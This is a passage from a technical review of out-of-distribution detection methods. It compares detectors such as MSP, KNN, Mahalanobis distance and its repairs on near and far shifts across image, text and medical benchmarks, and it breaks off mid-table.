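A more accurate classifier did not reliably make detection easier. Averaged over detectors and datasets, AUROC rose with accuracy up to about the level of the original ResNet-50, which classifies 76.2% of images correctly, and then declined slightly. Individual training recipes had much larger effects. A network with ordinary training and 75.9% accuracy had a mean AUROC of 88.9%. Another network, trained with CutMix, had 78.6% accuracy but a mean AUROC of only 79.7%. CutMix pastes part of one training image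 into another and mixes their labels. Replacing a network with a more accurate version of the same architecture could therefore make an unchanged detector perform worse.

The training objective may matter too. Genç compared four objectives on ResNet-18 and found that ordinary cross-entropy gave the most consistent results on near and far shifts. Each objective came with its own novelty score, so the differences could be due to the objectives, the scores, or both.

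Because Krumpl and colleagues keep the architecture fixed, they can attribute the differences to training, which was not possible in the ImageNet comparison of ResNet-50 and the transformers. Their detailed findings therefore cover only ResNet-50, though a smaller test with vision transformers supported the main ones.

### Novel inputs and ordinary mistakes

A classifier misclassifies some familiar images, and it tends to be less confident when it does. A score based on confidence therefore detects some of these mistakes as well as novel images. Krumpl and colleagues separated the two by measuring how well each score distinguishes correctly classified familiar images from misclassified ones, and then comparing novel images with each group.

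| Score | Mistakes against correct | Novel against correct | Novel against mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.75 | 90.72 | 67.70 |
| KNN | 63.15 | 89.13 | 83.96 |
| Gram matrices | 50.03 | 89.67 | 89.66 |

MSP is good at finding mistakes but often confuses them with novel images. The Gram detector is no better than chance at finding mistakes, and it separates novel images from familiar ones equally well whether or not the classifier was right. KNN falls between the two. Consistent with this, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that scores based on class probabilities were the best at finding mistakes on both VGG-13 and the ViT. In one of their examples, which compared six scores on CIFAR-10, energy came last.

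Whether a test includes misclassified familiar images can change which detector ranks higher. With only correctly classified familiar images, MSP scores 90.7% and KNN 89.1%. A standard AUROC includes all the familiar images, so it is an average of the last two columns, weighted by the classifier's accuracy. For a network with 76% accuracy, this gives about 85.2% for MSP and 87.9% for KNN, which reverses their order even though the network and the novel images are the same. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier left misclassified familiar images out of their novelty tests, which favours MSP relative to a standard AUROC comparison, however near or far the shift.

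## New classes and new styles tested separately

The far datasets in the earlier comparisons usually combine new classes with a new style, so a detector that does best on them may be responding to either change. Experiments on text, photographs and medical images separate the two changes, some more cleanly than others. On text and photographs, other scores lose most or all of their advantage over MSP when the classes are new but the style stays the same.

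### Text with new topics or a new genre

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, compared two scores on 14 pairs of English datasets. One was MSP, computed from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned as a classifier. The other was perplexity, computed from GPT-2, a model of similar size that they fine-tuned to predict the next word of the familiar text. For a text of $T$ words,

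$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to three successive words, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. Less probable words raise the perplexity, and a high perplexity suggests that the text is novel.

To explain why the two scores should differ, Arora and colleagues divide a text's features into two groups. Semantic features $\phi_s$ depend on the label, as "best" does in a positive review. Background features $\phi_b$, such as "movie" or "book", do not. If the two groups are independent, then

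$$p(x) = p(\phi_s)\,p(\phi_b), \qquad p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_b)\,p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y) \propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y)$$

The background term is the same for every class, so it cancels from the class probabilities but stays in the density. The same cancellation makes MSP insensitive to the uninformative axes in the constructed example for Mahalanobis distance (MD).

The table shows six of the 14 pairs. SST-2 and IMDB contain movie reviews, and Yelp contains reviews of businesses. SNLI, MNLI and RTE contain pairs of sentences, and the classifier has to decide whether the second follows from the first.

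| Familiar text | Novel text | Main change | Perplexity, AUROC | MSP, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5 topics | News, 36 other topics | Class | 60.2 | 78.9 |
| Wikipedia, 4 categories | Wikipedia, 10 other categories | Class | 75.4 | 88.8 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | Style | 98.7 | 57.5 |
| IMDB | Yelp | Style | 77.9 | 67.1 |
| SNLI | MNLI | Style | 96.7 | 75.6 |
| MNLI | RTE | Style | 68.0 | 76.5 |

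MSP wins both pairs with new classes. Perplexity wins 11 of the 12 pairs with a new style, where it averages 87.9% against 67.4% for MSP. The exception is MNLI against RTE.

Two pairs are weak evidence about new classes, but a controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. Detection with MSP improved as Arora and colleagues moved more news topics from the familiar side to the novel side. In a second experiment, they appended unrelated text to movie reviews, using Wikipedia for the familiar reviews and online comments for the novel ones. Detection with perplexity improved as the added text got longer.

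MSP's misses on new styles are less harmful than they look, because it did better on the styles that hurt the classifier's accuracy most. It reached at least 75.6% in the five style pairs where accuracy fell by more than 6 points, and at most 67.1% in the other seven. The SST-2 classifier was slightly more accurate on Yelp than on its own test data, so there was little reason to stop it from classifying Yelp texts. Li and colleagues report a similar case with BART, another language model, trained on MNLI. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar texts, confidence-based scores missed more than 92% of the texts from each of two other datasets.

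The text result resembles the usual pattern on images, in which logit-based scores do relatively better on near shifts. New topics from the same news site are a near shift, and perplexity, like MD, adds up a lot of evidence unrelated to class. However, perplexity is calculated from the probability a language model assigns to the words. It does not depend on the classifier's features, so it can detect a change that the classifier has learned to ignore. The comparison also involves two networks, so it doesn't meet the definition of a rank reversal. The choice of classifier matters too, since a larger RoBERTa closed much of the gap on IMDB against Yelp.

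Perplexity does not detect every change of style, either. Arora and colleagues also tested datasets that other researchers designed to expose weaknesses in language classifiers. Of the five that changed mainly the style, perplexity beat MSP on only one. When the change was adding "and true is true" five times, perplexity's score fell to 19.6%, because a language model gives repeated phrases a high probability. MSP was close to chance on most of these datasets.

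### Test photographs that contain familiar objects

A test of new classes needs images that contain none of the old ones, which is hard to guarantee when the classifier knows 1,000 classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the test sets commonly used with ImageNet. They found objects from ImageNet classes in 59.5% of the images from Places, 41.6% from SSB-hard, 25.6% from Textures and 4.9% from OpenImage-O. Some labels overlap, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other images the ImageNet object is incidental, such as an airplane in a picture of the sky.

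Such images penalise a detector for being right. Suppose a share $c$ of the supposedly novel images shows familiar objects. If the detector has an AUROC of $A$ on the truly novel images and $A'$ on the rest, the benchmark reports

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = (1-c)\,A + c\,A'$$

In SSB-hard, $c = 0.416$. A detector with $A = 90\%$ that correctly treats the familiar objects as familiar has $A' = 50\%$ and scores 73.4% on the benchmark. A worse detector with $A = 80\%$ might fail to recognise many of those objects and flag them as novel, giving $A' = 70\%$. It would score 75.8% and rank first.

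Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect of contamination on MSP and MD with a ViT. When they removed the contaminated images from Species, a set of plant, animal and fungus photographs, the share of novel images missed fell by 33.2 points for MD and 25.6 for MSP. On Places, it fell by 26.3 points for MD and 19.6 for MSP. Contamination had therefore made MD's advantage look smaller than it was.

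They built NINCO to avoid the problem. They checked every image for objects from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using a ViT's top five predictions as a reminder, and discarded unclear cases. But OpenOOD's near group for ImageNet also includes SSB-hard, so the weaker results of KNN and ViM on near shifts there may be partly an artifact. The CIFAR-100 reversals do not depend on either dataset.

### New classes from the same collection of photographs

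NINCO's images come mostly from outside ImageNet, so they may still differ from it in style. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to change only the class. They took their novel images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet's 1,000 classes come from, so both sets of photographs share a source and a selection process. They removed every class above or below a familiar one in the ImageNet hierarchy, because a class such as "frozen dessert" includes ice cream, which is a familiar class. They also removed all organisms, because categories such as "herbivore" overlap with familiar animals in ways the hierarchy does not record. After a manual check, 31,807 images from 637 classes remained.

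Detector performance did not influence what went into this dataset, whereas it did for OpenOOD's near group for ImageNet. The table gives AUROCs for nine detectors, averaged over 13 convolutional networks. OpenImage-O is one of OpenOOD's far datasets. For the last column, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared photographs of new classes with sketches of familiar ones, counting only the new classes as novel.

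| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | New classes against familiar sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 46.4 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 41.0 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 39.9 |
| Maximum cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 38.0 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 31.8 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 41.8 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 36.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0 | 64.8 | 30.7 |
| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 | 26.3 |

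On OpenImage-O, ASH leads MSP by 5.5 points and ViM by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH trails MSP by 0.3 and ViM ties it. The largest gain over MSP there is 0.9 points, from maximum cosine, which is maximum logit without the effect of feature length. The detectors that led MSP on OpenImage-O mostly lose their lead on ImageNet-OOD rather than fall clearly behind. ViM trailed MSP on OpenOOD's near group with ResNet-50, so its tie here suggests that the earlier deficit depended on the network or near dataset. MD and KNN trail MSP on both datasets, and by much more on ImageNet-OOD.

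Every detector scores below 50% in the last column, so each one usually rates a sketch of a familiar object as more novel than a photograph of an unfamiliar one. This happens about 74% of the time with KNN and 68% with ViM, but only slightly more than half the time with MSP.

Energy, ViM and ReAct detected new styles better than new classes even when both were about equally far from the training photographs. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested this with ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of familiar classes. They used a separate network, trained without labels, to measure how far each image lay from its closest ImageNet photograph, then grouped images at similar distances. This addresses the objection that sketches are easier to detect only because they look less like the training photographs than the new classes do. The result depends on one network's measure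 of visual distance, but that network was not the classifier under test.

They also ran the detectors on ResNet-50 networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so they give a detector no basis for telling new images from familiar ones, and a sound detector should score about 50%. The detectors did score about 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but they rated blurred images as novel and rated noisy images and ImageNet-R as familiar. Some of the response to style evidently comes from simple image statistics. This bias can't explain why the detectors flag ImageNet-R as novel on trained networks, though, because they rated it as familiar on untrained ones.

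Maximum logit's small gain over MSP on ImageNet-OOD comes from rating misclassified ImageNet photographs as more familiar. The two scores rank the novel images almost identically. When the task was to separate correctly classified photographs from everything else, MSP beat maximum logit by 2.8 points.

All 13 networks are convolutional, and MD did much better on a ViT in the earlier comparison. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) includes results for EVA-02, a large vision transformer. The best of 21 detectors on NINCO with this network was Mahalanobis++, a version of MD that first scales every feature vector to length one. It missed 16.9% of the novel images. The benchmark's own novel images come from the ImageNet validation set, so their style can differ even less. On these the miss rate was roughly 65%, which is 3.8 times the rate on NINCO and 3.5 times the rate on ImageNet-OOD.

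### Tissue slides, surgery videos and brain scans

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, tested 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets, grouped into three benchmarks that are each built around one classifier. The MIDOG classifier identifies dividing cells in tissue slides, the PhaKIR classifier identifies instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and the OASIS-3 classifier separates healthy brains from those with Alzheimer's disease on MRI scans. Each benchmark has near and far groups, plus a group in which only the style changes, for example because of a different scanner or surgical smoke.

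The near groups here mix the two kinds of change more than the CIFAR near groups do. Most of MIDOG's near datasets have a different scanner or stain as well as a different type of cancer. OASIS-3's near group includes CT scans of the same patients, because a classifier trained on MRI is unlikely to work on CT. Each cell in the table gives the AUROCs for style-only, near and far shifts.

| Score | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 |
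|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 53.4 / 55.9 / 80.9 | 32.0 / 50.2 / 32.5 | 37.0 / 53.5 / 78.5 |
| ODIN | 56.4 / 61.4 / 85.1 | 34.3 / 41.8 / 71.8 | 53.5 / 59.5 / 58.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 58.6 / 63.2 / 90.9 | 56.0 / 76.5 / 51.5 | 96.3 / 96.2 / 100 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 49.5 / 52.2 / 60.7 | 38.2 / 67.7 / 35.5 | 58.0 / 71.7 / 99.9 |
| KNN | 58.0 / 61.6 / 90.2 | 34.1 / 55.4 / 37.8 | 98.8 / 97.7 / 100 |
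| ViM | 59.7 / 62.7 / 84.8 | 72.4 / 81.1 / 55.3 | 98.8 / 98.4 / 100 |

MD, KNN and ViM beat MSP on both near and far shifts in all three benchmarks, so their order relative to MSP never reverses. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that scores using features do better than logit-based ones on medical images. That holds on the near groups of all three benchmarks and on the far groups of MIDOG and OASIS-3. On PhaKIR, MD, a feature-distance score, beats ODIN, a logit-based score, by 34.7 points on the near group but loses to it by 20.4 on the far group, which consists of bowel polyps and cataract surgery. This is the opposite of the usual reversal, in which logit-based scores lead on near shifts and feature-distance scores lead on far ones.

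MSP does badly on PhaKIR because the classifier is often more confident about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones. When it predicted "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar images and 94% on images from robotic surgery on pigs. It also gave "no instrument" a higher score on the polyp images than on familiar ones, and that label is arguably correct for a picture of a polyp.

Relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) performs worse than plain MD on all three near groups, although it was meant to help with near shifts. This may be because its formula keeps at most one fewer direction than there are classes, which leaves two directions for MIDOG and one for OASIS-3. With so few classes, most of the useful information may lie in the directions that RMD discards.

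Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that feature-based scores suit medical images because these images vary less than natural photographs and fall into fewer classes, but they did not test this. Sensitivity to style is another plausible reason, and the results for the highest-ranked detector, the multi-layer version of MD that Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, support it. This detector separated familiar cells almost perfectly from those of another species photographed with another scanner. It did much worse on a different human cancer from the same scanner and hospital, where only the class changes. It averages 96.1% on the near groups, with weights learned from validation images of the near datasets.

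### A trained class labelled as novel

Researchers often create a near shift by setting one class aside and calling it novel, which works only if the network and the detector never train on that class. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test on scanned documents in which both had trained on the supposedly novel class, memos. The detector, which was based on how a network responds to disturbances, scored 32.6%, far below chance.

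Balachandran then retrained the network without memos:

| Detector | Memos in the training data | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance-based | 32.6 | 91.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.5 | 93.7 |
| KNN | 63.4 | 92.4 |

The leak changed the order of the detectors as well as their scores. KNN led MD by 7.9 points with the leak and trailed it by 1.3 without it. A leak in only the near test could therefore create a false reversal in rank between near and far shifts.

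To find other leaks without retraining, Balachandran compared a classifier given labels showing which inputs count as novel with detectors fitted only to the training data. The classifier separates a leaked class almost perfectly because the network learned to recognise that class, while the detectors do poorly because the class is part of the training data. The test flags a leak when the classifier reaches at least 95% and the better of MD and KNN stays below 65%. It caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean cases.

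Balachandran then applied the test to 24 standard combinations of a familiar dataset, a novel dataset and a network. It flagged only ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the novel data, at 95.3% and 63.5%, both close to the thresholds. Balachandran attributes this to the difficulty of the task rather than a leak, which is convincing because the CIFAR-10 images are not in the CIFAR-100 training set. The audit gives no reason to doubt the CIFAR reversals, but it did not cover the ImageNet benchmarks.

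The paper also retracts an earlier claim that the gap between informed and ordinary detectors grows as the shift gets nearer. The original measure of nearness was circular because it was based on how easily a detector could find the novel inputs. With an independent measure, the correlation shrank from −0.79 to −0.035. OpenOOD's near and far groups for ImageNet are circular in a similar way.

### Recognising the dataset

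Some detectors use examples of novel data to set their weights. Researchers usually keep the images for fitting and testing separate, but both may come from the same dataset. The detector can then learn what that dataset looks like without learning much about novelty in general. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured this effect by comparing test results for detectors fitted on other images from the test dataset with results for detectors fitted only on other novel datasets.

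The comparison covers 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures. The table shows the average AUROC for a reference score that needs no novel data, for a linear detector fitted to all the features, and for a score with one constant chosen on OpenOOD's validation data.

| Detector | ImageNet, dataset seen / unseen | CIFAR-100, dataset seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|
| No fitting | 89.1 / 89.1 | 80.8 / 80.8 |
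| Linear detector on all features | 98.9 / 91.7 | 94.5 / 74.7 |
| One constant from validation data | 89.4 / 89.4 | 80.7 / 80.7 |

On ImageNet, fitting appears to improve the linear detector by 9.8 points, but the gain is only 2.5 points on an unseen dataset. On CIFAR-100, the apparent gain is 13.7 points, but the detector loses 6.1 points on an unseen dataset.

Lee and Kang explain the lost performance geometrically. Let $\Delta_t$ be the displacement from the average familiar input to the average input of novel dataset $t$, and let $\theta_t$ be its angle to the average displacement of the other novel datasets. Let $d'$ be the distance between the average novel and familiar scores, in standard deviations. For a linear detector,

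$$d'_{\text{seen}} - d'_{\text{unseen}} = \lVert \Delta_t \rVert\,(1 - \cos\theta_t)$$

If all the novel datasets lie in the same direction, the angle is zero and there is no loss. If the displacement has length 3 and the cosine is 0.5, $d'$ falls from 3 to 1.5 and the AUROC falls from about 98% to about 86%. The formula assumes that familiar and novel inputs share one covariance matrix, but its predictions correlated at 0.975 with the losses measured on ImageNet.

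Information about individual classes makes the problem worse. In one experiment, Lee and Kang gave a linear detector an input's distances from all the class means. In their original order, the distances show which classes the input resembles, and the detector lost 8.3 points on unseen ImageNet test sets. When they sorted the distances from smallest to largest, which removes that information, it lost only 3.1 points.

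This criticism applies most directly to the multi-layer version of MD. Part of its large early lead on far shifts probably came from recognising the dataset, and the same may be true of its first place in OpenMIBOOD. The criticism also applies to ODIN's original tuning, though tuning two settings leaves much less room to learn a dataset's identity. The main reversals in OpenOOD v1.5 are less vulnerable to this criticism, because the settings of KNN and ViM come from validation data, as did the single constant that lost nothing in this experiment.

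### Whether the scores answer the right question

Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They argue that feature-distance scores measure whether an input has unusual features and logit-based scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to assign, so neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. For example, an ImageNet photograph showing several familiar objects makes a classifier unsure, but it isn't novel. Logit-based scores could barely distinguish such photographs from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD, with an AUROC of about 60%.

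For feature-distance scores, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features of both familiar and novel images to estimate how well any detector using those features could do. On ImageNet-OOD, the classifier fell more than 5 points short of perfect, even with a very large version of DINOv2. Their claim that the remaining error is irreducible is too strong, because a nonlinear detector might find differences that a linear one misses. Arora and colleagues trained a simple classifier with access to the novel texts, intending it as an upper bound, but MSP scored 6.9 points higher on the news topics.

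Li's team also combined the two kinds of score by adding MD to MSP after putting them on the same scale. The sum helped some networks on Textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

Their example of misplaced confidence is the "striped" images from Textures. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that the stripes in this category often belong to a zebra, which is an ImageNet class, so the classifier may have been right to be confident about some of these images.

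Balachandran agrees that detectors without novel examples leave information unused, and measured how much worse they perform on clean data. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the best ordinary detector was 0.1 points behind the informed classifier. The gap was between 2 and 10 points on most near shifts, and 29 points on the hardest, a newsgroup about Mac hardware. So a score that measures something other than whether an input is novel can still detect novelty nearly as well as one that measures it directly, especially on easy far shifts.

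The measured reversals still hold under Li's argument, but generalising from them is riskier. If a detector wins because what it measures happens to match the test data, its rank may not carry over to another kind of novelty, even one with the same near or far label.

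## Repairs measured on both near and far shifts

A repair can raise a detector's AUROC on near shifts and lower it on far ones, so judging it requires both figures. Relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) and Mahalanobis++, which first divides every feature vector by its length, are both repairs to Mahalanobis distance (MD). On ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, both beat plain MD on near and far shifts, but RMD does slightly better than Mahalanobis++ on near shifts and much worse on far ones.

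### Two repaired versions of Mahalanobis distance

*Don't Replace, Complement* gives near and far AUROC for both repairs, alone and together, on three networks.

| Score | ResNet-50, near / far | Swin-T, near / far | ViT-B/16, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD | 55.44 / 74.10 | 75.20 / 91.51 | 79.03 / 92.65 |
| RMD | 76.71 / 86.17 | 78.22 / 92.27 | 79.99 / 92.61 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 74.71 / 95.13 | 78.92 / 93.67 | 79.87 / 93.29 |
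| Both repairs | 75.75 / 85.22 | 79.70 / 92.44 | 80.07 / 92.64 |

On ResNet-50, RMD leads Mahalanobis++ by 2.0 points on near shifts and trails it by 9.0 on far ones. RMD beats MSP, the simplest score, by less than a point on each, so RMD's subtraction makes MD perform about as well as MSP. Mahalanobis++ trails MSP by 1.3 points on near shifts and leads it by 9.9 on far ones, which is the usual reversal between a logit-based score and a feature-distance score.

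RMD's lead on near shifts comes entirely from SSB-hard, where it scores 71.5% and Mahalanobis++ scores 66.4%. On NINCO, the other near dataset, Mahalanobis++ is one point ahead. Many SSB-hard images contain familiar objects, so the better detector can score lower there. The reversal between the two repairs is therefore less certain than their large gap on far shifts. It also depends on the model: RMD's near lead is only 0.1 points on ViT-B/16, and Mahalanobis++ wins on both kinds of shift on Swin-T.

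RMD's subtraction discounts features unrelated to class, which can make it miss far-novel inputs. On ResNet-50, RMD's far average is 12 points higher than MD's, but it scores lower on Textures (86.7% against 89.8%). The harm is much clearer when the subtraction follows normalisation. AUROC then rises by 1.0 point on near shifts but falls by 9.9 on far ones, and on Textures it drops from 98.3% to 81.2%.

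The number of features may explain why the loss is so large on ResNet-50. It has 2,048 features, but RMD can use at most 999 directions when there are 1,000 classes. The two transformers have 768 features each, so RMD can use every direction. With these networks, the subtraction lowers Mahalanobis++'s results on far shifts by only 0.7 and 1.2 points. The networks differ in other ways, so this comparison supports the explanation without proving it.

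### Why dividing by length helps

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein investigate why MD works well on some networks and badly on others that classify at least as accurately. MD missed 31.3% of the novel images in NINCO with one vision transformer, but 58.2% with SwinV2-B, a more accurate classifier.

MD treats the features of each class as Gaussian. In a high-dimensional Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the length of a vector hardly varies:

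$$\lVert h \rVert^2 \approx \lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances. With 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, for instance, the average length is about 32 and its standard deviation about 0.7, or roughly 2%. When Müller and Hein compared the lengths in SwinV2-B with samples from the fitted Gaussians, the real lengths varied much more, both within classes and between them.

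Unequal feature lengths make a shared covariance misleading. Suppose class A has short features with a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and class B has long features with a standard deviation of 3. If the classes are equally common, the shared variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. A novel input 4 units from class A's mean is four of that class's standard deviations away, but adds only 16/5 = 3.2 to the distance. An ordinary member of class B two standard deviations from its mean is 6 units away and adds 36/5 = 7.2, so it looks more novel than the novel input.

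SwinV2-B showed this kind of error. Inputs with longer features got larger distances, whether they were familiar or novel. Many novel images had short features, so MD accepted them. Detection improved when Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the features of novel images and got worse when they shortened them.

Mahalanobis++ removes length from the calculation in three steps:

1. Divide each training feature vector by its length, $z(x) = h(x)/\lVert h(x) \rVert$, as KNN usually does.
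2. Compute the class means and the shared covariance from the scaled vectors.
3. Scale a new input's features in the same way and compute its ordinary MD.

A single covariance then fits the classes better. Müller and Hein measured how far each class's variance deviated from the shared variance, averaged over all directions. In SwinV2-B, this deviation fell from 0.26 to 0.12, and the share of NINCO images that MD missed fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. In the vision transformer where MD already worked well, the deviation was 0.05 before and after.

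Across 44 ImageNet networks, normalisation reduced the average share of novel images that MD missed from 42.5% to 34.9%. The same change to RMD reduced it from 41.8% to 38.9%. Mahalanobis++ did worse than MD on only three networks. Two were vision transformers whose feature lengths already behaved as a Gaussian model predicts. The third was a ResNet-50, where the share rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. In the table above, a different ResNet-50 gained more from normalisation than either transformer. The two ResNet-50s were trained differently, and the one that did worse with normalisation was about five points more accurate as a classifier. This agrees with Krumpl and colleagues' finding that a new training recipe can change how well a detector works on the same architecture.

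Normalisation also fixed some failures on extremely far inputs. Müller and Hein tested detectors on 17 kinds of synthetic image, such as random noise and plain colours. With SwinV2-B, MD missed at least 10% of the images in ten of the 17 kinds, while Mahalanobis++ missed fewer than 10% in every kind. Plain images cause little activity in the network, so their features are short.

However, the repair does not remove the reversal against logit-based scores. On SwinV2-B, Mahalanobis++ misses fewer far-novel images than energy on average (13.3% against 30.4%), but it misses more on the two near datasets (46.7% against 43.1%). The ranking also reverses on CIFAR-100. For a ResNet-18, *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) reports that Mahalanobis++ trails energy by 7.6 points when the novel images come from CIFAR-10 and leads it by 6.2 points when they are house numbers.

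### Multiplying neighbour similarity by confidence

NNGuide repairs neighbour distance by multiplying an input's similarity to its nearest training features by its energy:

$$s_{\text{NNGuide}}(x) = E(x) \cdot \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \in N_k(x)} \big(-E(x_i)\big)\, z(x)^\top z(x_i)$$

Here $N_k(x)$ contains the $k$ stored inputs with the highest similarity to $x$, after multiplying each similarity by the stored input's confidence, $-E(x_i)$. Confident inputs have strongly negative energy, so a familiar input gets a low novelty score.

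Leaving out the neighbour weights makes it easier to see why a product could help on both kinds of shift. Suppose a familiar photograph has a negative energy of 12 and a similarity to the training images of 0.8, so the product is 9.6. A near-novel image may also have a similarity of 0.8 but a negative energy of only 7, which gives 5.6. A far-novel image may have a negative energy of 15 but a similarity of only 0.4, which gives 6. Energy alone would accept the far-novel image and similarity alone would accept the near-novel one, but the product is lower for both than for the familiar photograph.

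In *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that NNGuide improves KNN on near shifts but weakens it on far ones. They use iNaturalist as the near dataset and Textures as the far one. The table shows AUROC for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K.

| Score | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| KNN | 94.71 | 95.42 |
| NNGuide | 97.38 | 91.72 |
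| NNGuide with Feature Bank Enhancement | 98.12 | 93.26 |

OpenOOD v1.5 counts both datasets as far. *Don't Replace, Complement* reports that, with this grouping, NNGuide beats KNN on ResNet-50 by 9.0 points on near shifts and 4.3 on far ones. NNGuide loses to KNN only on Textures, by 2.3 points, so the supposed loss on far shifts is limited to images of texture.

NNGuide has a more serious problem on transformers. On ViT-B/16, it trails KNN by more than 16 points on both near and far shifts. Energy also does badly on that network, and multiplying the neighbour similarities by a poor confidence score makes them less reliable.

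Feature Bank Enhancement changes the stored training features, not the new input. Liu, Wu and colleagues found that extreme training features can lie closer to novel inputs than to familiar ones, which makes the novel inputs look familiar. For each feature dimension, they compute the mean and set a limit at a chosen percentile of the distances from it. They then move any stored value farther from the mean than this limit to exactly that distance. If the mean is 1 and the limit is 0.5, a stored value of 2.4 becomes 1.5.

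The method improved NNGuide on both iNaturalist and Textures, and raised its average AUROC over five datasets from 92.85% to 93.73%. On Textures, it closed less than half of the gap by which NNGuide trailed KNN. Liu, Wu and colleagues did not test it on SSB-hard or NINCO, so the gain on iNaturalist is weak evidence that it helps with novel classes that closely resemble familiar ones.

### A second score made for near shifts

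In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim propose PLUS, which measures whether an input is unusual for its predicted class in the few directions most typical of that class.

To find those directions, PLUS uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each feature vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The dictionary has 6,144 entries, and the autoencoder may use at most 32 of them for any one image. The rest of the method works as follows:

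1. Train the autoencoder on the normalised features of the training images.
2. For each class, select the 16 dictionary directions with the highest average activation.
3. Replace these 16 directions with perpendicular ones that span the same subspace, and store them as the columns of a matrix $Q_c$.
4. Project up to 300 training images of the class onto the subspace, and compute their mean $m_c$ and covariance $S_c$ there.
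5. For a new input with predicted class $c$, measure its Mahalanobis distance from the class mean within the subspace:

$$u(x) = \big(Q_c^\top z(x) - m_c\big)^\top S_c^{-1} \big(Q_c^\top z(x) - m_c\big)$$

The 16 directions have to stay fixed for each class. Two images of the same class typically activate quite different dictionary entries, so distances would not be comparable if the subspace were chosen separately for each image.

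PLUS then adds $u$ to the score $s$ of an existing detector. The two have different units, so Shin and Kim subtract the mean of each and divide by its standard deviation, both calculated from correctly classified familiar images in a validation set:

$$S(x) = \frac{s(x) - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s} + 0.5 \cdot \frac{u(x) - \bar{u}}{\sigma_u}$$

If an input scores 0.5 standard deviations above the familiar average on the existing detector and 3 above on $u$, the total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. The weight of 0.5 on $u$ is the same for every detector and network, and the procedure requires no novel images.

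Shin and Kim added PLUS to 18 detectors on seven ImageNet networks. AUROC on near shifts rose in all 126 combinations. The table shows six of them.

| Detector and network | Near AUROC, before → after | Far AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, ResNet-50 | 76.02 → 79.30 | 85.23 → 89.64 |
| KNN, ResNet-50 | 68.56 → 75.31 | 90.30 → 94.14 |
| ASH, ResNet-50 | 78.17 → 81.34 | 95.74 → 95.61 |
| Mahalanobis++, ResNet-50 | 74.71 → 78.23 | 95.13 → 95.45 |
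| MSP, ViT-B/16 | 73.52 → 78.13 | 86.04 → 88.44 |
| Mahalanobis++, ViT-B/16 | 79.87 → 81.09 | 93.29 → 92.26 |

AUROC also rose in 321 of the 378 tests on individual far datasets, and no drop exceeded 1.8 points. Drops were most common on Textures, where half the detectors got worse on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. On those networks, $u$ alone reached only 74% to 78% on Textures, compared with about 89% on iNaturalist. Shin and Kim suggest that close-ups of texture contain no object or scene that would look wrong for the predicted class.

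For Mahalanobis++ on ViT-B/16, PLUS raised AUROC by 1.2 points on near shifts and lowered it by 1.0 on far shifts. Most of the near-shift gain came from SSB-hard, where AUROC rose by 2.0 points, compared with 0.4 on the less contaminated NINCO. But contamination is unlikely to explain the benefit in general, because NINCO results improved in 125 of the 126 combinations.

Adding PLUS narrows the rank reversals but doesn't remove them. On ResNet-50, KNN trails MSP by 7.5 points on near shifts and leads it by 5.1 on far ones. When both include PLUS, KNN trails by 4.0 points on near shifts and leads by 4.5 on far ones.

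### Which parts of PLUS produce the gain

Shin and Kim replaced parts of PLUS to find out what produces the near gain. The table gives near AUROC for Mahalanobis++ with various added signals, all at a weight of 0.5. (The figure for PLUS on ViT-B/16 differs slightly from the main result.)

| Added signal | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.87 | 74.71 | 78.92 |
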